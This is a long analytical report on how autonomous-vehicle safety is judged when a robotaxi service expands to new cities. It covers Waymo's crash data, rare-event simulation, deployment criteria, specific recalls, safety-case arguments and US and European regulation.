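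TechSpot also mentions that Waymo's roads are slower, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance. The crash records are consistent with this. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. None of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits above 45 mph, compared with a fifth of human drivers' crashes. Neither comparison adjusts for speed limits directly, although Waymo's weighting by district captures some of the difference. The first condition for reweighting is therefore in doubt for a new city with many fast main roads, and it fails for one with snowy winters, since none of Waymo's five cities has much snow.

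Some of the reduction in injuries comes from cars with nobody in them. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car, and 81% of those caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with passengers. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. This suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the result.

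The weakest point of the IIHS study is probably its judgement of which crashes people would report. Teoh and colleagues checked this against signs of police involvement, which appeared in 68% of the crashes they had marked "yes", 42% of the "maybes" and 16% of the rest. They consider their count conservative, but if the 16% also holds for the 308 driverless Waymo incidents they excluded, about 49 of those had some police involvement. Adding them all would raise Waymo's rate from 1.28 to about 2.3, which is 44% below the human rate. This estimate is pessimistic because an officer at the scene doesn't always file a report.

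The study is also not fully independent of Waymo. It relies on Waymo's own mileage figures and on crash descriptions that the companies wrote, and two of its three researchers had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff. None of this implies that the figures are wrong, and Waymo faces federal penalties if it conceals crashes. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS's president described the finding as holding "on a limited scale", which seems about right.

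### Reaching rare crashes by simulation

A simulator can produce dangerous situations far more often than they occur on a road. Drawing ordinary traffic at random and counting crashes is the simplest approach, but it wastes almost all the computation on driving without crashes. If a policy crashes once per million miles, estimating that rate to within 20% takes 96 crashes, or 96 million simulated miles.

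Importance sampling makes the dangerous conditions common and then corrects for having done so. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a situation $x$ on the real road and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. The estimated crash rate after $N$ simulated miles is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{crash in } x_i]\; \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)} .$$

Suppose a policy crashes only when a pedestrian steps out just as the car ahead brakes hard. A pedestrian steps out in one mile out of 1,000, the car ahead brakes hard in one mile out of 100, and the two events are independent. If the policy crashes in a tenth of the miles that have both, its true crash rate is $0.001 \times 0.01 \times 0.1$, or one crash per million miles.

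The engineer now runs 4,000 simulated miles in which each event has a probability of one half. About 1,000 of them contain both events, and about 100 end in a crash. Each crash gets a weight of $(0.001/0.5) \times (0.01/0.5) = 0.00004$, so the estimate is $100 \times 0.00004 / 4000$, which is again one crash per million miles. With 100 crashes, the margin of error is about 20%. Random driving would have needed about 24,000 times as many miles.

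Another technique, splitting, suits crashes that develop in stages. The engineer first estimates how often the car comes within 3 metres of someone, then restarts many runs from those moments to see how often it comes within 1 metre, and then does the same for contact. If each stage has a probability of 1 in 100, the probability of contact is 1 in a million, although no single stage is hard to observe.

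The weights have the same form as those for moving between cities. If pedestrians in the new city step out five times as often, every weight and the predicted rate rise fivefold, and the operator doesn't need to run another simulation. An operator could measure such frequencies with human-driven cars before launching.

Rare-event sampling removes the need for enormous numbers of runs, but the estimate still depends on every assumption about the new place. It excludes any dangers that the designers left out. If the test never generates a cyclist riding the wrong way, the estimate omits those crashes, and the calculated margin of error does not account for them. An error in $p(x)$ also causes an error in the estimate, and the simulator must accurately model how the car and everyone else would behave.

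Testers can replay real fatal crashes in simulation instead of inventing dangerous scenarios. Waymo reconstructed deadly crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is better evidence about deaths than the fleet's mileage so far. But the sample contains only human mistakes in one suburb, so it can't show whether the software makes fatal mistakes of its own.

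### When the software keeps changing

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) that road testing has to start again after every change to the software, because the car's behaviour affects what other drivers do and old recordings therefore can't be used to check a new planner. They want at most one death per billion hours of driving, about a thousandth of the rate they estimate for human drivers. Testing for that takes on the order of a billion hours, or 30 billion miles. Even then, a system that averages one failure per billion hours would have a 37% chance ($e^{-1}$) of showing no failure.

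They also reject simulation as a solution, arguing that proving a simulator realistic is at least as hard. They instead propose formal rules about distances and right of way that a planner can be proved to follow.

The figure of 30 billion miles assumes a demanding target, and showing parity with human drivers would take about a hundredth of that distance. The point about changing software applies whatever the target. Waymo's 271 million miles combine many software releases, and the company says that splitting the miles by release would leave too little data for each. In the IIHS figures, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but the 2023 rate is based on only 16 crashes, so the fall could be due to chance. The mix of cities also changed between the two years.

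Waymo answers that the record is a test of the process it uses to approve every new version, and that a process with good results so far is likely to keep producing them. This argument is reasonable for small updates but weaker for a redesigned planner or a very different city, where the process has to catch failures that haven't come up before.

How much evidence a single release can provide depends on the type of crash. Suppose a release drives 20 million miles before it is replaced. At the injury crash rate in the IIHS study, it would have five or six injury crashes. If an update doubled that rate, there would be 11 or more a little over half the time. A count that high would be rare at the original rate, so the operator would have a fair chance of noticing the increase. But a release twice as likely as a human driver to be in a fatal crash would still complete its 20 million miles without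 one 41% of the time.

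## How do operators and regulators decide that a new city is ready?

An operator builds up most of its crash record in a city after opening there, so when it decides whether to open, it has only its record from other places and its results from local testing. Outsiders see little of that testing.

### From mapping to paying passengers

Waymo opened its robotaxi service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on 1 September 2026. It had spent a year preparing in Denver, according to Axios' *Waymo officially launches in Denver on Tuesday* (2026). Its cars started driving in San Diego in late 2025, according to The Robot Report, and Waymo announced on 20 November in *From the road* (2025) that cars would reach Tampa within days.

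People drive the cars at first. Claims Journal's *Waymo Continues to Broaden US Robotaxi Footprint* (2025) gives the usual order as detailed mapping and data collection, then supervised autonomous driving, then restricted passenger access. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced on 8 July 2026 that the company would soon remove the human specialist from behind the wheel in these three cities and Las Vegas, and that only employees would ride at first.

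The public launch came 55 days later, so the employee-only phase was too short to measure a crash rate. If 50 cars had each driven 100 miles a day for all 55 days, they would have covered 275,000 miles. A fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of covering that distance without a police-reported crash. The phase is better suited to finding practical problems, such as pick-up points that block traffic or streets where cars get stuck.

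In Hindustan Times' *Waymo to roll out driverless vehicles in 4 new US cities*, a Waymo spokesperson lists training the driving system among the preparations for Denver, along with mapping roads and building local teams. The Denver launch was therefore not zero-shot transfer. The first service area there covers 60 square miles, and Waymo is inviting riders gradually.

FinanzNachrichten's *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026) reports that in Denver and San Diego, Waymo uses only its new Ojai minivan, which carries the sixth generation of its driving system. Most of Waymo's crash record presumably comes from the older Jaguars, so using it to judge safety in these cities means applying it to a new vehicle as well as a new place. Denver also gets snow, which is rare in the five cities in that record. Waymo opened in September, which put off the hardest weather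 until the service was already running.

Waymo's July plan included Las Vegas, but the September launch did not. Infobae's *Los robotaxis de Waymo continúan su expansión* (2026) reports that Nevada's transport authority did not approve a permit until August. The permit covers up to 1,000 vehicles over the next year in the county that includes the city. Its timing may explain the delay, although Waymo may also have wanted more testing.

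Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) describes months of validation on local streets but gives no results for any of the three cities. Its only safety figure, a 94% reduction in crashes with serious injuries, comes from cities where Waymo was already operating.

### What Waymo checks before it removes the driver

The most detailed public account of the decision is *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), in which Waymo staff set out twelve criteria for approving a new release of the driving system. Waymo says in *Safe to Deploy* (2025) that it applies the same analysis when it enters a new area. An engineering journal published a version of the paper in January 2026, and Waymo (2026) was still referring readers to the criteria that September.

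| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design limits and foreseeable misuse, and the measures against them |
| Cybersecurity | How easily someone could attack the service, and how bad the result would be |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each written requirement |
| Collision avoidance | Results in simulated conflicts that another road user starts |
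| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving, and cars that staff have to retrieve |
| Rules of the road | Scores on groups of test scenarios, and violations per mile or per encounter |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
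| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, each judged by its worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Known risks above "very low", with deadlines for resolving them |
| Field safety | New hazards seen in service, with the option of suspending all or part of it |

Two of these compare the car with human drivers. For collision avoidance, the benchmark is a model of a sober driver who is already looking at the danger, which is a stricter standard than the human average. For predicted collision risk, Waymo combines collisions and near misses from testing and earlier service with simulations of how they could have turned out, then compares the result with an adjusted human crash rate.

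In a new city, local traffic law changes which rules to test, and the human crash rate used for comparison has to suit that city. Favarò and colleagues define the "context" of a release as the vehicle, the operational design domain, the locations and the size of the deployment. This context can change both the tests and the targets.

The owner of each method runs the analysis and writes a report. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. A Safety Board then approves or refuses the release.

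The board also decides how to deploy the release. It can leave a condition such as dense fog out of the domain, release the software to a few cars first, cap the fleet's total mileage, and divide that mileage unevenly between cities. If the board thinks the injury crash rate in a new city could be as high as 3 per million miles, a cap of 100,000 miles before the next review would limit the expected number of injury crashes to 0.3. The cap limits the harm if the prediction was wrong, though it doesn't make the car safer per mile.

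Favarò and colleagues leave out the targets and quantitative benchmarks, arguing that industry and regulators should first agree on which measures to use. That is a reasonable order for writing a standard, but without the targets nobody outside the company can tell how good a score has to be. Waymo also combines the twelve results by judgement instead of by formula, so an outsider could not reproduce a decision from the pass marks alone. They would also need the results for the city, the local problems found in testing, and the mileage the board allowed.

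Waymo's internal checks are partly independent, because certified safety specialists who did not develop the methods write the safety case and another internal reviewer looks for bias. But all of them work for Waymo, and the paper describes no outside body that has to agree before the human driver leaves the car.

### One model for every city

Waymo also presents its system as general. *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) calls it a "generalizable Driver" and describes the same procedure for every new city. Engineers compare its driving in the new city with a proven baseline, identify local characteristics, and refine the software where needed. Waymo says these local differences are becoming fewer with each city. It could support this by publishing how many it found in each one and how serious they were.

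Generalisation may also depend on the type of road. Panigrahi, a Waymo executive, told Fast Company (2025) that motorways took years to validate but look much more alike across states than surface streets do. This is plausible for lane layouts and signs, but less so for roadworks, which Waymo's cars soon had trouble with.

Tesla and the British developer Wayve are each building a single learned model meant to drive wherever there are roads, with much less preparation for each city. Tesla offers driverless rides in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, but a Fast Company reporter found a human attendant in the driver's seat of a Tesla robotaxi in San Francisco in late 2025. Wayve planned to offer driverless rides in London in 2026, but Engadget's *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public* reports that Wayve is unlikely to do so this year, and that Waymo and Baidu face the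 same technical or regulatory delays there.

These launches are weak evidence of how well a model drives in places outside its training data. They show where a company was willing to operate, but not how much local driving the model had learned from beforehand. Once a service is running, its cars record the local streets every day, and if those recordings enter the training set, the city is no longer unseen. Drives with a supervisor on board are also hard to interpret, because the supervisor may take over just before the failure that the test was supposed to reveal.

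A convincing test of a general model would start with frozen software and a list of every city that supplied training data. An independent tester would then choose routes in cities not on the list. The model must not have practised in simulations of those cities either, since practising on the new city's map accounts for much of NOMAD's success. The tester would record every takeover, simulate what the car would have done without it, and compare the results with those from similar roads in a familiar city. Without this comparison, a low takeover rate might only mean that the new routes were easy.

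The result would also need to include the number of miles driven. If a company reported three takeovers to prevent a collision in 3,000 miles, the 95% range for the true rate would run from about one every 4,850 miles to one every 340. That is enough to reject a claim that the car could drive without a supervisor, though even 3,000 miles with no such takeovers would be too few to establish that it could.

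### A flooded road in San Antonio

Waymo began carrying the public in San Antonio in February 2026 (Waymo, *Ready to Ride*, 2026). On 20 April, an empty Waymo car there reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. The Next Web (2026) reports that nobody was hurt.

The company's account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, so the fault existed throughout the driverless fleet, and the flood in San Antonio exposed it.

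Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. This works like a distance threshold, except that the limit comes from a forecast and a map instead of the policy's training data. When Waymo filed the report in May, it was still working to improve how its cars decide what to do when they reach floodwater.

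Ordinary test driving could easily have missed the fault, because a city can go months without a serious flood and supervised cars may stay off the road during one. A targeted test would have been much more likely to find it. The car had detected the water, so engineers only needed to check whether it would stop. They could have done that in simulation, or on a closed track with shallow water that the software treated as deep.

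The hazard had also been foreseen. In the recall report, Waymo describes the new limits as "additional" restrictions, which implies that it already had some. Favarò and colleagues had used rain to illustrate why mileage should be divided carefully between cities, since two cities can both be within the permitted range of rainfall and still get different amounts. Waymo may have relied on its restrictions to keep cars away from deep water, and tested less thoroughly what a car would do if those restrictions failed.

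### Motorway construction in Phoenix and the Bay Area

Waymo's second recall of 2026 followed problems in two of its oldest markets, where only the road type was new. The company had opened motorway rides to passengers in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area the previous November.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes one event in Phoenix on 11 April and five more on 19 April. In each, a car failed to recognise the signs closing a ramp and drove past them into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area then drove between the cones closing a lane and into an active construction zone. Waymo restricted motorway driving again the next day.

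The first set of measures evidently didn't cover the second situation. Waymo says that in the Bay Area events, the car sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes drove between the cones because it gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard.

The final remedy combined several changes:

- New software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority, and slows the car if it may already be in one.
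- Operational changes help keep cars out of roadworks planned in advance.
- Remote staff can do more to help a car that has entered a zone anyway.

Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, began to resume motorway driving on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

Earlier testing should have been able to find the Phoenix failure. Closed ramps are normal on motorways, the roadworks were planned, and a simulator can place a closure sign at any exit. The Bay Area failure would have been harder to anticipate where a second hazard pushed the car towards the cones, because testing each hazard separately would not have shown how the car chose between them.

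Five of the events happened on one day and seven on another, so the cars probably shared a cause each time. Human drivers who meet a confusing closure make different choices, but every car in a fleet runs the same software and may repeat the same mistake. A fleet can therefore build a long clean record and then fail several times in one evening, when a situation it has not met before occurs on a busy route. Calculations such as the rule of three don't account for this because they assume independent events.

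### Stopped school buses

American traffic law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cause was a conflict between waiting for school buses and the software's features for not blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a release dated 20 August changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do, it sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car moved off to clear the path.

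On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring detected the first event that the company later traced to this fault. Engineers identified the cause in October after noticing that such events had become more frequent, and the company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. It reported 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

Ordinary test driving would have been a poor way to find the school-bus problem. Federal investigators put Waymo's mileage that autumn at about 2 million a week, and the 12 citations fall within about seven weeks, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a 100,000-mile test drive would have had only an 8% chance of including an event that led to a citation. Events without a citation were surely more common, which would have made the problem easier to find. But the software came out at the end of the school holidays, so road tests just before then would have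 met few school buses.

A scenario test counts encounters instead of miles. If the fault occurred in one stop out of 50, 150 simulated stops with different bus positions would have a 95% chance of revealing it at least once. Waymo's criteria already included test scenarios for traffic rules, with minimum scores. Either those scenarios didn't include this kind of encounter, or the scores didn't show the change. Waymo doesn't say which in the recall report.

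Waymo's vehicles continued to pass school buses illegally after the software update. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall* reports that Austin's school district had videos of 20 illegal passes since the first week of classes in August, including several after the update. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked. The agency says most of the incidents it is examining happened after November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

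There was probably more than one cause. Austin's count begins in August, weeks before the first event that Waymo linked to the prediction change. Waymo also gave a different explanation for a case in Atlanta, where one of its cars came out of a side street, paused, and drove round the front of a bus while students were getting off. The company said in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* that the lights and the stop sign were not visible from the car's angle. Correcting the prediction of other vehicles' intentions would not fix that problem.

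It is less clear that local conditions played a part. School buses operate all over the United States, and Austin found its cases by reviewing footage from its buses. Cities where nobody reviewed such footage may have had similar events without knowing it.

The district had also asked Waymo to stop driving during the district's busiest school bus hours. Waymo declined and disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. The company had narrowed its operating domain immediately after the flood and the motorway events, so it could have done the same here. Its Safety Board considered how often people pass school buses illegally before deciding on a recall. Waymo said its updated cars did better than human drivers, but a school district may reasonably want a higher standard.

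### The argument for adding one city

Safety engineers organise such evidence in a safety case. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) describes the case's central claim as being that the vehicle can operate in its domain without unreasonable risk. An argument breaks each claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. Under UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that centres on a safety case, the developer chooses the evidence and an assessor checks whether the argument is complete and sound.

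ISO 21448 is an international standard for hazards that arise although nothing has broken. The flooded road is a clear example, since the sensors detected the water and the computer worked as designed, but the design led to the wrong decision. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes how an engineer gets from this standard to a test:

1. Choose a benchmark for acceptable risk, such as the accident rate in the target market or the performance of a comparable system already in use.
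2. Turn it into an acceptance criterion, which limits how often a particular hazardous behaviour may cause harm.
3. Choose test methods, and turn the criterion into validation targets that a test can pass or fail.

For example, suppose an operator accepts at most one injury per 100 million miles from passing stopped school buses, and estimates that one illegal pass in 50 would injure someone. The car can then make at most one illegal pass per 2 million miles. By the rule of three, showing this on the road takes 6 million miles without an illegal pass. If a car meets a stopped bus every 500 miles, the same target allows one failure in 4,000 encounters, and 12,000 representative encounters in simulation without a failure would be enough. Both figures vary by city, because human accident rates and the number of school buses vary.

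A safety case for adding Denver might look like this. It is an illustration, not Waymo's own case.

- **Claim:** Driverless rides in 60 square miles of Denver, on listed road types and in listed weather, pose no unreasonable risk up to a stated mileage.
  - **Argument:** Every condition in the area is familiar from other cities, newly tested, or excluded, and monitoring limits the harm from mistakes in this list.
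    - **Claim 1:** The record from earlier cities applies to the conditions Denver shares with them.
      - *Evidence:* crash and near-miss rates by road type, adjusted to Denver's mix of roads, and supervised driving that matches them.
    - **Claim 2:** The car handles what is new in Denver.
      - *Evidence:* a list of local rules, road layouts and weather, with test results for each item.
    - **Claim 3:** The car avoids excluded conditions, or gets out of them safely.
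      - *Evidence:* tests of weather limits, road closures, stopping places and remote help.
    - **Claim 4:** The operator will notice an error in claims 1 to 3 before it does much harm.
      - *Evidence:* mileage caps, the time monitoring took to find earlier faults, and tests of how fast the fleet can be stopped.

The recalls show which claims in such a case can fail. In San Antonio, the limits on where and when cars could drive did not stop one from reaching the water, and the car then made the wrong decision, so claim 3 failed twice. The construction zones exposed a gap in claim 2. The repair for the school bus fault was finished about eight weeks after the first known event, which is direct evidence about claim 4.

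The word "every" is the hardest part of the argument to support. ISO 21448 requires developers to consider unknown scenarios as well as known ones, and Favarò and colleagues track how often new types of dangerous scenario turn up. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, turns such a count into a forecast. If engineers have logged 10,000 unusual encounters in a city and 30 types have appeared exactly once, about 30/10,000, or 0.3%, of the next encounters will be of a type they have never seen. A fleet with 1,000 unusual encounters a week should expect about three such encounters in its first week. The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, so a count from Denver's summer would not cover its winter.

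### What has to be argued again

Adding a city within the same domain mainly affects claims 1 and 2, while adding a road type or a kind of weather changes more of the argument. Stopping in the lane is much more dangerous on a motorway than on a city street, so when Waymo added motorways, it could not simply reuse its arguments about the car's fallback under uncertainty. It also needed a new human crash rate for comparison, because the rate on motorways is different. Arguments about things like protection against hackers could stay largely unchanged.

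*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) recommends developing the safety argument together with the system and maintaining it afterwards, with the car's response to leaving its operating domain as a worked example. This approach makes it easier to trace which claims a change affects. An argument written after the design is finished is more likely to defend decisions engineers have already made.

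Evidence from earlier driving keeps some value when the context changes, but it is hard to determine how much. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) uses conservative Bayesian inference to combine what is known from before a change with weighted evidence from after it, which reduces the amount of new driving required. The paper considers a car that stays in one city while the season changes, where weather and traffic data suggest that the new season has fewer hazards. Moving to a new city is harder because the streets and drivers also change and there may be more hazards. An operator could not justify the same reduction in new driving without evidence that the new city is no more dangerous.

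### What the law asks for a new area

No US federal agency approves robotaxis city by city. NHTSA collects crash reports, investigates possible defects, and oversees recalls. It recorded about 120 crashes a month involving automated driving systems in the first four months of 2026, up from 85 a month in 2025, according to the Hindustan Times. Fleets also grew, so the increase doesn't show that the cars got worse.

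Most of this assessment happens after cars are on the road. NHTSA began investigating Waymo after a media report that one of its self-driving taxis had not stopped for a school bus in Atlanta. The Independent's *Waymo under investigation after report self-driving taxis didn't stop for school bus* reports that NHTSA thought similar events had probably happened before, given how many miles the cars had driven. After Austin's school district wrote to Waymo, an NHTSA official emailed the company to ask whether it had stopped driving when school buses were running and whether it had a fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

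A robotaxi recall also differs from an ordinary one because Waymo owns all the cars, so it can change them within days and doesn't need to notify any owners. For the school bus fault, it had installed the fix before its board decided on a recall. The recall filing still puts a description of the fault and the remedy on the public record, and NHTSA can later check whether the remedy worked.

States grant permission to start, and their rules differ. Infobae notes that some require one permit to run driverless cars on public roads and another to charge passengers. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the cars may drive without a human, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. A launch in San Diego therefore needed approval from both. Nevada's permit for the Las Vegas area limits the number of cars, which restricts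 exposure as Waymo's internal mileage caps do, except that the state sets the limit.

Europe uses type approval, in which an authority assesses a type of vehicle or system before the manufacturer may put it on the market. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) compares two sets of rules as they stood in early 2025. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 covers the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, and UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping. Both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and take human driving as the baseline.

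The EU regulation ties the criteria for acceptable risk to the system's operational design domain, while the UN regulation refers to no specific domain. Under the EU rule, a company that wanted to add Munich to an approval based on warm, dry cities would therefore have to justify the risk for Munich's conditions. If Munich already fell within the approved domain, the criteria might not need to change, even though the car had never driven there. The San Antonio flood was a similar case, because Waymo had already judged its cars ready to drive in that city.
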